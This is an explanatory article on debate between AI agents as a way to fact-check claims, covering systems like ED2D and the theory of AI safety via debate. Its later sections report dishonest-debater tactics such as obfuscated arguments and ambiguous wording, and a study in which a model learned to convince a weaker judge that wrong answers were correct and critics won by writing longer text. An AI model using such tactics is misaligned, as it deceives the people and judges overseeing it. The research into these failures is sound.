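# Evidence-based debate between AI agents as a way to correct misinformation and persuade people

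## Correcting false claims, and why researchers tried debating agents

Evidence-based debate between AI agents is a form of automated fact-checking. One team of AI programs argues that a claim is true, another argues that it is false, and both can draw on outside material. A judge, usually another AI program, then picks a side, and the user gets the verdict and a record of the debate. Researchers first built these systems to sort true claims from false ones. Since 2025, some have also shown the debates to people to find out whether reading one changes what they believe and what they would share.

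*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) defines misinformation as information that is "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading, regardless of its source or intention". This includes accurate statements that mislead, which a system that can only answer "true" or "false" cannot handle well. The paper's example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, a death that US health authorities were investigating. The headline was technically accurate, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had killed the doctor. Facebook users shared the article more than any other story between January and March 2021.

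### How people check a claim, and why they check so few

Full Fact's *How we fact check* describes the British charity's fact-checking method. Staff work out what the speaker meant, including any assumption behind the stated fact, and ask the speaker for a source. They gather evidence, aiming for at least two sources on the central point, and consult experts when they don't know enough about the subject themselves. They then write an article explaining the evidence, which a second researcher reviews before publication. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents and found that they followed much the same routine. Earlier research had summarized it as choosing a claim, searching for evidence, assigning a verdict and writing it up.

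Checking a single claim this way takes from under an hour to a few days, according to *Automated Fact Checking* (2018), a survey of early attempts to speed up the process. Meanwhile, politicians give dozens of interviews a day and social media users publish millions of posts. Full Fact (2025) says its team can go through only "a tiny fraction" of them.

The fact-checking workforce is not growing either. In the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on June 1, 2026. Ten had opened during 2025 and more than thirty had stopped. Of the 141 organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, 38.3% had cut staff during the year, and 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. This is partly because many of them relied on money from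 Meta, which ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025.

Platforms have tried having users correct false claims. On X, volunteers write "community notes" that appear under misleading posts once enough contributors with differing views rate them helpful. Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026), in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, reviewed 21 studies and found that volunteers are faster and cover more posts than professional fact-checkers, while people generally trust the professionals more. But many notes never reach the public, and others arrive after the post has spread, so even a large number of corrections can have little effect.

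*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides automated fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production, which are roughly the steps a human fact-checker follows. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% of organisations had built AI tools into their work, mostly for research and translation, but only 5.8% expected AI to take the lead within three years. A debate system that goes from claim to verdict to written explanation with no person involved is well beyond what most working fact-checkers are asking for.

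### Models, agents and evidence

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Researchers call a language model an agent when they give it instructions, a role, such as an epidemiologist arguing that a claim is false, and sometimes tools, such as a search engine. One model can play every part in a debate, including the judge, because each part is just a different set of instructions.

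Because language models predict plausible words, they sometimes produce a fluent, specific sentence with no basis in fact, such as a reference to a court case that never happened or a study nobody ran. This is called hallucination, and it is one of the worst faults a fact-checker could have, since the invented detail looks like evidence. A model's knowledge also stops at some date, and false claims are often about more recent news.

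Evidence retrieval is the standard remedy for both. The system turns the claim into a search query, fetches passages from Wikipedia or the wider web, and adds them to the model's instructions, so the model can draw on them as well as on its memory. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that this method assumes the retrieved passages are trustworthy and that a claim is true if it agrees with them. When the source is wrong, the verdict may well be wrong too, even though it comes with a citation. Warren and colleagues add that these systems mostly use ordinary search engines, which rank pages by relevance rather than by how well they would settle whether a claim is true.

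### Why a label might not be enough

If the system correctly judges a claim false, the simplest response is to label the post "false". Debunking usually also includes explaining why the claim is false. There is decent evidence that the explanation helps, though less evidence than one might expect.

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw no fact-checks. Others saw either a bare flag on each misleading post, attributed to experts or to ordinary users, or a short note giving the reasons. Compared with no fact-check, expert flags raised people's ratings of how misleading those posts were by 7.1 percentage points, and notes raised them by 9.6. People also trusted the notes more than the flags. The extra trust apparently came from the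 reasons rather than the authorship, because people trusted a bare flag from ordinary users slightly less than one from experts.

The advantage nearly disappears, however, on discernment, which counts belief in true posts as well as false ones. The notes raised it by 6.4 points and the expert flags by 6.1, a difference well within chance. The flags made people less suspicious of every post without a flag. That inference was sound in this experiment, because every misleading post had a flag. On a real platform most false posts go unchecked, and a reader who takes the absence of a flag as a good sign will often be wrong. So the experiment may well understate how much giving reasons helps in practice, although Drolsbach and colleagues did not test that.

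Explanations may also last longer. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, had people rate false headlines, read corrections, and rate the headlines again, both immediately and after a delay of a week in one experiment and a month in the other. Some corrections repeated the false headline with a label saying it was false. Some gave only the true details. The most durable kind showed the labelled falsehood and then the true details. All of them faded, especially among people who no longer remembered seeing a correction. (The combined version also stayed on screen longer, which could account for some of its advantage.)

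This result is mildly reassuring for debate, since a debate about a false claim repeats it many times, and in these experiments repetition did not on average leave people believing the claim more than they had at the start. But a debate also includes the best case that one team of agents could make for the false claim, which is much stronger material to show a reader than a labeled headline.

Some explanations of automated verdicts seem to be useless or even harmful. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system justified its verdict by highlighting words or pointing to similar examples. Neither method affected how true people thought a news story was or whether they meant to share it, but both made people rely too much on the system when its prediction was wrong.

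### Where the debating came from

Debate entered AI safety research as a way to supervise AI systems, not to correct misinformation. One way to train an AI system is to have people judge its behaviour, but this fails when the task is too complicated for them to judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a game in which two agents take turns making short statements about a question and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the agents learn by playing against each other. The researchers hoped that a person who could not answer the question unaided could still judge the debate, because each agent would have an incentive to expose the other's errors.

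In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels while the two agents competed to convince it. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Classifying pixels is very different from reading an argument, but experiments on people have since given the idea some support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges mostly got no comparable benefit.

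Starting in 2023, other researchers used debate to get better answers from existing models, an approach called multi-agent debate. In Du and colleagues' version, several copies of a model answer the same question, compare answers and revise them. In Liang and colleagues' version, agents argue "tit for tat" and a judge decides the outcome. Researchers did not have to train the debaters to win or read their arguments, because they only needed the final answer.

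Arguments for one of these two lines of work may not support the other, even though the two look similar. The 2018 proposal relies on agents that have learned, through many games, what survives an opponent's scrutiny, whereas a model that is only instructed to argue one side has had no such training.

The first substantial use of multi-agent debate on misinformation was *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025). In its system, D2D, two teams of agents held a formal debate before a panel of AI judges, with the debaters working from memory alone. Han, Zheng and Tang used the debate to detect misinformation, and they measured success by how often the panel's verdict matched the correct label.

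Its successor, ED2D, added evidence retrieval, but the larger change was that the debates were now given to readers. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) argued that labelling a claim false does little to help people resist the next one, and that earlier systems produced pages of reasoning and then ignored them. They recruited 200 native English speakers and compared ED2D's debates with articles by professional editors at Snopes, an American fact-checking site. They also tested what happened to readers when ED2D was wrong, which developers of persuasive systems have an obvious motive to skip.

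*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) traces the same shift in other work on automated fact-checking, from predicting verdicts, to adding short justifications, to generating whole articles that a fact-checking organisation could publish.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A system meant to change minds can work in at least three senses: it can reach the right verdict, it can persuade people, and it can persuade them only when it is right.

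Researchers can measure a system's accuracy without readers by comparing its verdict on each claim with that of experts. ED2D, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, agreed with Snopes on 349 of 448 claims, or 78%.

Testing whether a debate persuades people requires readers and a control group that sees only the claim. For false claims that ED2D had correctly labeled false, the control group judged 63.6% correctly, compared with 80.4% for people who saw ED2D's debate. This is a success in a sense, but the same result would appear if readers ignored the arguments and copied the verdict.

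Telling those apart requires showing people the system's mistakes. For false claims that ED2D had called *true*, accuracy was 59.6% in the control group and 42.0% among those who saw the debate. Han and colleagues had only 25 people in each condition, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. But accuracy rose by about 17 points when the system was right and fell by about 18 when it was wrong, which is not what we would expect if the debates persuaded people only when the system was right. Human correctors have the same problem. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* reports experiments with more than 6,600 people in the UK, Italy and Germany, in which comments from ordinary users that wrongly flagged true news as false made people believe it less.

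Suppose a system moves readers equally far whether it is right or wrong, and it is right 78% of the time. Its mistakes cancel part of the good it does, so the net benefit is roughly 78 minus 22, or 56% of what a flawless system with the same persuasive force would achieve. At 50% accuracy the net benefit is zero, however convincing the prose. The benefit grows if the system makes fewer mistakes or if its mistakes are less convincing. Debate ought to make mistakes less convincing than an ordinary one-sided explanation would, because a reader who suspects that the judges got it wrong can read the losing side's case.

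## How an evidence-based debate system checks a claim

ED2D uses most of the procedure of D2D, the earlier system whose agents argued from memory, and adds a search for evidence partway through the debate. Han and colleagues published the instructions they gave D2D's agents, which show in some detail how a claim is debated.

### Roles, teams and stages

A model first labels the claim's subject in one or two words, such as "politics" or "health". It then writes each debater a short professional profile to suit that subject, for example a public health expert with a master's degree and more than 15 years of experience. The same model, GPT-4o, plays every agent, so the profile adds no knowledge, but it presumably steers the model towards points a specialist would raise. D2D did somewhat worse when Han and colleagues gave every agent the same generic profile.

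In D2D, four agents argue that the claim is true and four argue that it is false. Each agent must keep to its side, however weak the case. This rule follows the "tit for tat" debates of Liang and colleagues and is meant to stop the agents from agreeing too early. Six more agents act as judges, making 14 in all.

The debate has five stages:

1. **Opening:** each team makes its case.
2. **Rebuttal:** each team looks for weaknesses in the other's argument.
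3. **Free debate:** the teams respond to the latest points, take up unresolved contradictions and can introduce new evidence.
4. **Closing:** each team sums up its strongest points.
5. **Judgment:** the judges score both teams.

Free debate lasts one round by default. In a small test of D2D, with 50 texts in each length group, one round worked best for texts under 100 words and three rounds for texts of 300 to 400 words.

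Language models can only take in a limited amount of text, so the agents share a compressed memory of the debate. Before each turn, a model summarises what both teams have said, including their evidence, main rebuttals and any unresolved contradictions. The next speaker works from this summary, which cuts repetition and keeps the debate on topic. However, later speakers never see anything the summary leaves out.

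That could matter most when the debate is judged, because D2D's published instructions give the judges the summary rather than the transcript. Han and colleagues say that ED2D's judges observe the full dialogue, but also that all agents share the compressed memory, so it is unclear how much of the original wording reaches the judges.

### How ED2D finds evidence

To search for evidence, ED2D first uses a model to pick out up to five important entities, concepts or relations from the claim. It turns these into Wikipedia queries and gets back a ranked list of passages. A model then classifies each passage as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. The debaters use the supporting and refuting passages in the free debate, and the system keeps the neutral ones for the judges.

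The evidence arrives in the third stage, so the opening statements and rebuttals still rely on what the model learned in training. The search terms come from the claim, not the debate, so if a debater cites an interview with a doctor, the system doesn't look it up in any of the four steps. Wikipedia is good for background but often has nothing on a rumour that started last week.

The third step, classifying the passages, is itself a small fact-check. Suppose the claim is that drinking strong liquor prevents COVID-19, and the search finds a passage about alcohol-based hand sanitiser. A model could misclassify the passage as support. The debate gives the other team a chance to point out that the passage is about cleaning hands, not drinking alcohol, which is an advantage over a system that goes straight from classified passages to a verdict.

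### How the judges share out 35 points

After the closing statements, one judge writes a neutral summary. Each of the other five judges scores the teams on one dimension: factuality, source reliability, reasoning quality, clarity or ethics. Each of these five divides seven points between the two teams, in whole numbers.

The five judges therefore hand out 35 points. If the team defending the claim gets *A* points, the other gets 35 − *A*. A tie would need 17.5 points each, which whole numbers cannot produce, so 18 points always win. (This also depends on the number of dimensions being odd. With six, there would be 42 points, and the teams could tie at 21.)

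Han and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the liquor claim, which comes from the Chinese social network Weibo. The affirmative team opened with anecdotes and a misquoted statement from a doctor, while the negative team opened with epidemiology. In the rebuttal, the negative team cited the original interview to correct the quotation, and the affirmative team questioned the credibility of mainstream media. When the affirmative team also brought up traditional Chinese spirits, the negative team replied with World Health Organization thresholds for how strong ethanol must be to inactivate the virus.

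| Dimension | Team arguing "true" | Team arguing "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 | 5 |
| Source reliability | 1 | 6 |
| Reasoning quality | 2 | 5 |
| Clarity | 3 | 4 |
| Ethics | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **25** |

The verdict, "fake", is correct, but the negative team produced both the interview and the WHO thresholds from memory. The team won six of the seven points for source reliability even though no agent had opened a source.

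It is also odd that clarity and ethics count towards whether a claim is true, since people can argue clearly for a false claim and some true claims are unpleasant or even irresponsible to spread. These two dimensions carry 14 of the 35 points, enough to change the result. Suppose the team defending a true claim wins factuality and source reliability by 5 to 2 each, loses reasoning by 3 to 4, and loses clarity and ethics by 2 to 5 each. It loses the debate by 17 points to 18, and D2D labels the claim fake. An accurate report of a rare but frightening vaccine side effect might lose this way if the ethics judge thought publicising it would do harm.

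Han and colleagues tell each judge to score how convincingly the teams support their positions "relative to the truth", which should discourage a judge from rewarding style alone. This protection is only partial, because they give the judge the name of the dimension without defining "clarity" or "ethics".

D2D became less accurate on both of its main benchmarks when Han and colleagues had it judge factuality alone, which is some evidence for the broader scoring. The false items in those benchmarks may also have tended to be unclear or irresponsible, in which case the extra dimensions would help there but not against a polished falsehood. Or five scores may be less noisy than one. Having five judges all score factuality would help to separate these explanations, but Han and colleagues do not report such a test.

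Dividing a fixed number of points between two teams also hides how good their arguments were. If both teams argue badly, one of them still gets at least four points out of seven. The judge in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) instead scores each agent separately, so both sides can get low scores. It scores eight dimensions from 0 to 5, using written descriptions of the levels. For factual grounding, 5 means several specific facts that are all verifiable and accurate, and 0 means false or contradictory statements.

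D2D and ED2D also cannot decline to answer. The original Weibo dataset labels posts such as "The stock market is booming again" and "It's heartbreaking!" as fake, although the first is too vague to check and the second makes no factual claim. Han and colleagues removed posts like these before their main tests, which is reasonable when measuring accuracy, but members of the public will not filter their questions as carefully.

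Small changes to the debate can also flip a close verdict. When Han and colleagues reversed the order in which D2D's teams spoke, 12 of 200 verdicts changed. Renaming the teams "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed 9 of 200. The score moved by five points or less in every case, so these must have been fairly close decisions. A reader who sees only "real" or "fake" doesn't know whether the score was 18–17 or 25–10.

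### The toilet-flushing case and what the reader sees

Han and colleagues illustrate ED2D with the claim that flushing a toilet with the lid open can release pathogens into the surrounding air. Snopes had rated the claim true in an article that CIMPLE Explorer, a database of published fact-checks, dates to February 24, 2025. According to APIC, an association of infection-control professionals, scientists have long known that flushing can do this, and the plume can travel five feet or more.

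The affirmative team used summaries of scientific findings from Wikipedia to explain how flushing creates bioaerosols, tiny airborne droplets or particles that can carry microbes. It also argued that public toilets pose a preventable hygiene risk. The negative team objected that there was little direct evidence of harm and that worrying about toilets would distract people from better-established routes of infection. The judges sided with the affirmative team, citing its stronger use of evidence, its clearer reasoning and its appeal to the precautionary principle.

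They reached the right verdict, but part of the debate was irrelevant to the claim. The negative team mostly argued about whether the germs make people ill, which the claim does not mention. The precautionary principle, roughly that we should guard against a serious harm before we are certain of it, is a good reason to close the lid but not evidence that pathogens get into the air. Human fact-checkers at Full Fact begin by working out what the speaker meant. Han and colleagues describe no such step in ED2D, so its teams can debate different questions.

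ED2D then gives the user the label and a structured summary of the main arguments, the evidence-based rebuttals and the points in dispute. In the reader experiment, Han and colleagues showed participants the verdict with the full transcript and the retrieved evidence. A careful reader can check the arguments against that evidence, but there is a lot to read. Each response can run to 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, so one full-length speech from each of the eight debaters would come to about 6,000 words. Han and colleagues also built a public website where people can enter their own claims and read the debates.

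### Other ways to run the debate

ED2D searches for terms in the claim, even if the debate depends on a different point. The system in *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) can search for something new in every round. One of its two debaters searches a stored collection of Wikipedia articles, and the other searches the live web. Each search returns three documents. After the first round, each debater sees the other's answer and can rewrite its own query in response.

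Tool-MAD's debaters also have no fixed sides. Each one judges whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell, and they try to reach agreement. This means no agent has to defend an absurd position, but it also means there may be no agent arguing against the answer the group is moving toward.

Repeated searching may help only a little. Jeong and colleagues sampled 200 claims from each of four benchmarks, and rewriting the queries improved accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, or five claims, on any of them. Giving the debaters different search tools made a larger difference.

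Agreement ends a Tool-MAD debate early only if both answers also pass two automatic checks. For the first, *faithfulness*, a model breaks the answer into separate statements and checks each against the documents that the debater retrieved:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{statements the documents support}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}$$

An answer with eight of its ten statements supported scores 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7. For the second score, *answer relevance*, a model writes several questions that the answer would fit, and the system measures how close they are in meaning to the original question. The threshold for this score is 0.8. If the debaters still disagree or score too low after three rounds, a judge decides, taking both scores into account.

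A faithfulness check would have helped with the liquor debate. It would have lowered the negative team's score for citing the interview and the WHO thresholds, unless a retrieved document contained them. But an answer that accurately repeats a false web page still gets a perfect faithfulness score.

Many claims may not need a debate at all. Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, built a system for health claims that starts one only when the retrieved articles disagree. It collects ten articles, and a model judges whether each is relevant and whether it supports the claim (+1) or refutes it (−1). Each article also gets a weight from 0 to 6, one point for each of six features of a scientific paper, such as an experimental setup or a discussion of limitations. The agreement score is the weighted average over the relevant articles:

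$$\sigma = \frac{\sum \text{weight} \times \text{verdict}}{\sum \text{weight}}$$

The system labels a claim supported if its score is 0.7 or more and refuted if its score is −0.7 or less. It sends claims with scores in between to debate. If all ten articles are relevant and have equal weights, nine supporting articles and one refuting article give a score of 0.8, so there is no debate. Eight supporting and two refuting give 0.6, which leads to a debate. On three sets of health claims, the system settled between 50% and 65% without debate. The weights are a rough guide to quality, since a poor study can have all six features and a sound summary from a health agency may have few of them.

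When there is a debate, Chen and colleagues give each side an equal number of articles, all favouring that side. An 8–2 split therefore becomes two articles on each side. The judge sees only the debaters' statements, which may not show that most of the articles favoured one side, a problem journalists call false balance.

The judge can ask for more rounds, up to five, but must then choose a side. *ZoFia* (2025), another fake-news detector, also allows up to five rounds, but if its judge is still undecided, the system reports insufficient evidence. *ZoFia*'s evaluation counts that answer as an error, so a developer who wants a higher score has a reason to make the judge guess.

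In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) present DebateCV, a system with four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. They modelled it on PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation whose staff hold "star chamber" sessions to challenge one another's assessments. Two debaters argue from the same evidence, and a moderator ends the debate when their arguments stop changing.

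One test claim was that Daniel Andrews, then premier of the Australian state of Victoria, had sold water rights to China. Both debaters relied on inference, one from Chinese ownership of water rights and the other from the lack of any recorded sale. The moderator correctly answered that there was not enough evidence, whereas ED2D would have had to call the claim true or false.

But a moderator with a neutral option may use it too often. With an untrained Llama 3.1, Meta's model, as moderator, DebateCV labelled the evidence conflicting for 26.2% of the claims that did not deserve that label. According to He and colleagues, the moderator may have been inclined to agree with both debaters. After they trained it on debates about 3,068 claims with known verdicts, the rate fell to 1.5%.

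For each claim the moderator had got wrong, another agent received the correct verdict and used the debate to write a justification for it. The moderator then learned to prefer this version to its own. This seems to be a good way to teach the moderator the right verdicts, but less obviously a good way to teach it to explain them, because the other agent already knew the answer and only had to make it sound reasonable.

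Other designs do not leave the verdict to a language model. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert each vote, and a fixed rule combines their votes. The skeptic has a veto, except when a majority finds the claim supported. Anyone can work out afterwards why the panel reached its decision.

TruEDebate, presented in *The Truth Becomes Clearer Through Debate!* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has two teams and formal stages much like D2D's but does not use search. One agent summarises the debate, and a trained neural network then predicts whether the news is true from the text of the news item and a map of how the arguments relate to one another. The user gets the summary and the debate record as the explanation, but neither shows how the network weighed the arguments.

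## Why opposing arguments should favour the truth, and when they do not

Researchers who build debate systems assume that the truthful side will usually have the better arguments. The central claim of Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal is that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They did not claim to have proved this, and wrote that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

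Debate should favour the truth because a liar needs a story that fits every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent only needs to find one place where it doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. The honest player says that a small rectangle in the picture contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims that the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player can reveal to the judge. In informal games, the honest player usually won.

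The game works because nobody can fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debating a rumour has much the same problem when neither side has accessible evidence.

Debate also favours the truth more when the liar has to commit to one lie. In the six-pixel digit experiment, the judge was 88.9% accurate when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% accurate when any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Debaters in a fact-checking system commit only to "true" or "false", which is a much looser commitment, so a team defending a false claim can switch from one explanation to another without changing sides.

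The 2018 proposal also lets both agents choose their answers, even the same one, so neither has to lie. In ED2D, one team must always defend the wrong answer, so the system's accuracy depends on that answer being harder to defend.

### Competing advocates in economics

Economists had studied a similar problem much earlier. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when someone can make good decisions using only information from people who want to influence the outcome. The information in their model is verifiable, so these people can be vague or leave things out, but they cannot say anything false.

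Under those rules, a sufficiently sceptical listener may not need a debate. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) gives the example of a seller who describes a food as "not more than 30% fat". If the buyer always assumes the worst and reads this as exactly 30%, the seller gains nothing by being vague, and the buyer does as well as someone who knows all the facts. But the buyer has to know which facts matter and what the seller wants.

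Competition can make up for a listener's naivety or lack of information if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party then has a reason to reveal whatever the other hides. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough without this strong opposition.

ED2D's two teams are about as opposed as two parties can be, which should favour the truth. That opposition helps less when debaters can say false things, as ED2D's can. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, studied two opposed advocates who both know the truth and can misreport it, with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In some equilibria the listener always chooses correctly, but these depend on implausible beliefs. In the more plausible ones, each advocate sometimes lies and the listener sometimes chooses wrongly. Earlier work on courts had found that letting two sides argue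 always beats an inquisitorial procedure, in which the court itself investigates, if the facts are verifiable. Vaccari found that the inquisitorial procedure can be better when they are not fully verifiable.

Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, compared two opposed sources with a single biased one. Under their rule for choosing among equilibria, adding the second source helps the listener if the two are otherwise alike, or if the second has enough to lose by lying. If neither condition holds, the second source may add more distortion than it removes.

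Together, these models give fairly good reason to prefer debate to one-sided advice, and weaker reason to prefer it to a neutral investigation. They also suggest why retrieval matters. A human advocate who lies may lose a reputation or a lawsuit, but a language model playing a role for ten minutes risks neither, so the main risk in making a false statement is that the opponent or the judge may catch it. Retrieved passages make it more likely that they will.

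### When a debate improves on its judge

Suppose a judge working alone reaches the right verdict with probability *a*, and the true side wins a debate before that judge with probability *w*. The change in accuracy from holding the debate is

$$\text{gain} = w - a$$

so debate helps only if *w* is greater than *a*. It is not enough for the truth to win more often than not.

Suppose a judge working alone gets 70 out of 100 claims right. If the true side wins 80 of the 100 debates, debate adds ten correct verdicts. If both teams argue equally well whatever the truth, and the judge simply picks the better performance, the true side wins about 50, so the judge gets about 20 fewer claims right than without debate.

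In the second case the transcript carries no information. We can see this from Bayes' rule, which says how a judge should update on a transcript *T*:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid T)}{P(\text{false}\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid \text{true})}{P(T\mid \text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

If a true claim and a false claim are equally likely to produce that transcript, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the judge should keep its original opinion. A judge that did this would still get 70 claims right. Accuracy falls below that when the judge treats eloquence as evidence.

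Debate can also raise average accuracy while lowering it on easy claims. Suppose 50 of the 100 claims are easy, and the judge alone gets 45 of those right but only 25 of the 50 hard ones. With debate, it gets 42 easy claims and 38 hard ones right. Debate raises the total from 70 to 80, but debating only the hard claims would raise it to 83. This is a reason to skip the debate when the retrieved articles largely agree, as Chen and colleagues' health system does, provided that agreement is a good sign that a claim is easy.

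### Why talking among similar agents may not help

In many multi-agent debates, like those of Du and colleagues, copies of a model compare and revise their answers without taking fixed sides, and often vote at the end. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, the discussion does not change each agent's expected chance of being right.

In their model an agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to its weight. It then sees everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. Say there are five identical agents, each with a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average three of the five will answer correctly. The expected new probability is

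$$\frac{6+3}{10+5}=0.6$$

In a particular debate, it rises to 11/15, or 0.73, if all five happen to answer correctly, and falls to 7/15, or 0.47, if only one does. But these changes average out to zero. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

Voting does help in this model when each agent is right more often than not. If five agents are independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time before any discussion. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a popular misconception, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

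Choi and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks of arithmetic, medicine, logic and similar subjects. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 72.1% accuracy. Five copies averaged 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a simple vote and no debate. Longer debates did not help. When every agent saw every answer, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

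The proof needs two main assumptions. First, the agents that each agent listens to must, on average, believe in the correct answer as strongly as it does. This holds when the agents are identical and all see one another's answers. Second, agents must count answers without weighing the reasons for them. This excludes most of what people normally mean by debate, so the theorem is better read as a baseline than as a conclusion about debate.

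Outside evidence can make debate favour the truth. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models evidence as extra weight added to some answers. It helps only if the correct answer's share of the added weight exceeds its current share of the total. In the example above, the weights are now 9 and 6, so the correct answer has a probability of 0.6. If a search adds five units of evidence and four favour the truth, the probability rises to 13/20, or 0.65. If only two do, it falls to 11/20, or 0.55. Evidence that favours the truth 55% of the time would make these agents slightly worse, because 55% is below their current 60%.

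*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate also raises the expected belief in the correct answer if agents give more weight to confident peers and more confident agents are more likely to be right. Some models may already do something similar. Zhao and colleagues found that debate gave no gain over voting with Qwen2.5-3B, but a persistent gain with the newer Qwen3-4B.

Choi and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly to ED2D, because its debaters never change sides or vote. Fixed roles have an advantage, since one team always argues for the correct label, whereas five agents free to choose their own answers might all start out wrong. But the judges still have to work out from the arguments and evidence which team is right.

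### Arguments too tangled to check

Even a judge who weighs reasons carefully can lose track of a long argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues for this claim, says that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the argument contains several substantial false claims among many true ones. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of error. If one of a hundred steps is wrong and the judge has time to check five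 at random, the judge has a 5% chance of finding the error.

A judge cannot simply distrust every such argument, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Whether the argument is honest or not, one debater says the whole chain is sound, the other says it contains a mistake, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Conspiracy theories that rest on dozens of small anomalies seem well suited to this tactic, although Barnes and Christiano did not test any.

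Their dishonest debaters also used simpler tricks, such as avoiding precise answers, using words ambiguously and settling on a meaning later, or making statements that were each correct but misleading together. Barnes and Christiano reduced some of these problems with stricter rules. One rule was cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of a debater saved earlier in the debate, without access to what came later. This exposes shifting meanings. ED2D's free debate has no equivalent. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the tangled arguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since published theoretical work on that problem, but the fact-checking systems described here use ordinary exchanges of arguments.

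A debater can sometimes win just by writing more. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions before a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were correct. With a critic limited to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic's messages grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text.

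This shows that training against an opponent can work, but Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably exploit the judge by default. ED2D allows speeches about five times as long as their limit. Its debaters have not had thousands of games to learn the judge's weaknesses, so the danger may be smaller.

### Testing whether the truth has an advantage

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested the premise from the debater's side. They argued that a model defending a falsehood it "believes" isn't lying, and might argue as well as an honest opponent. So they measured four models' opinions on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, asking each question repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another from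 both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, as the premise predicts. However, when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments by the same debater without being told the debater's opinion, it rated the arguments *against* that opinion as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to include more evidence.

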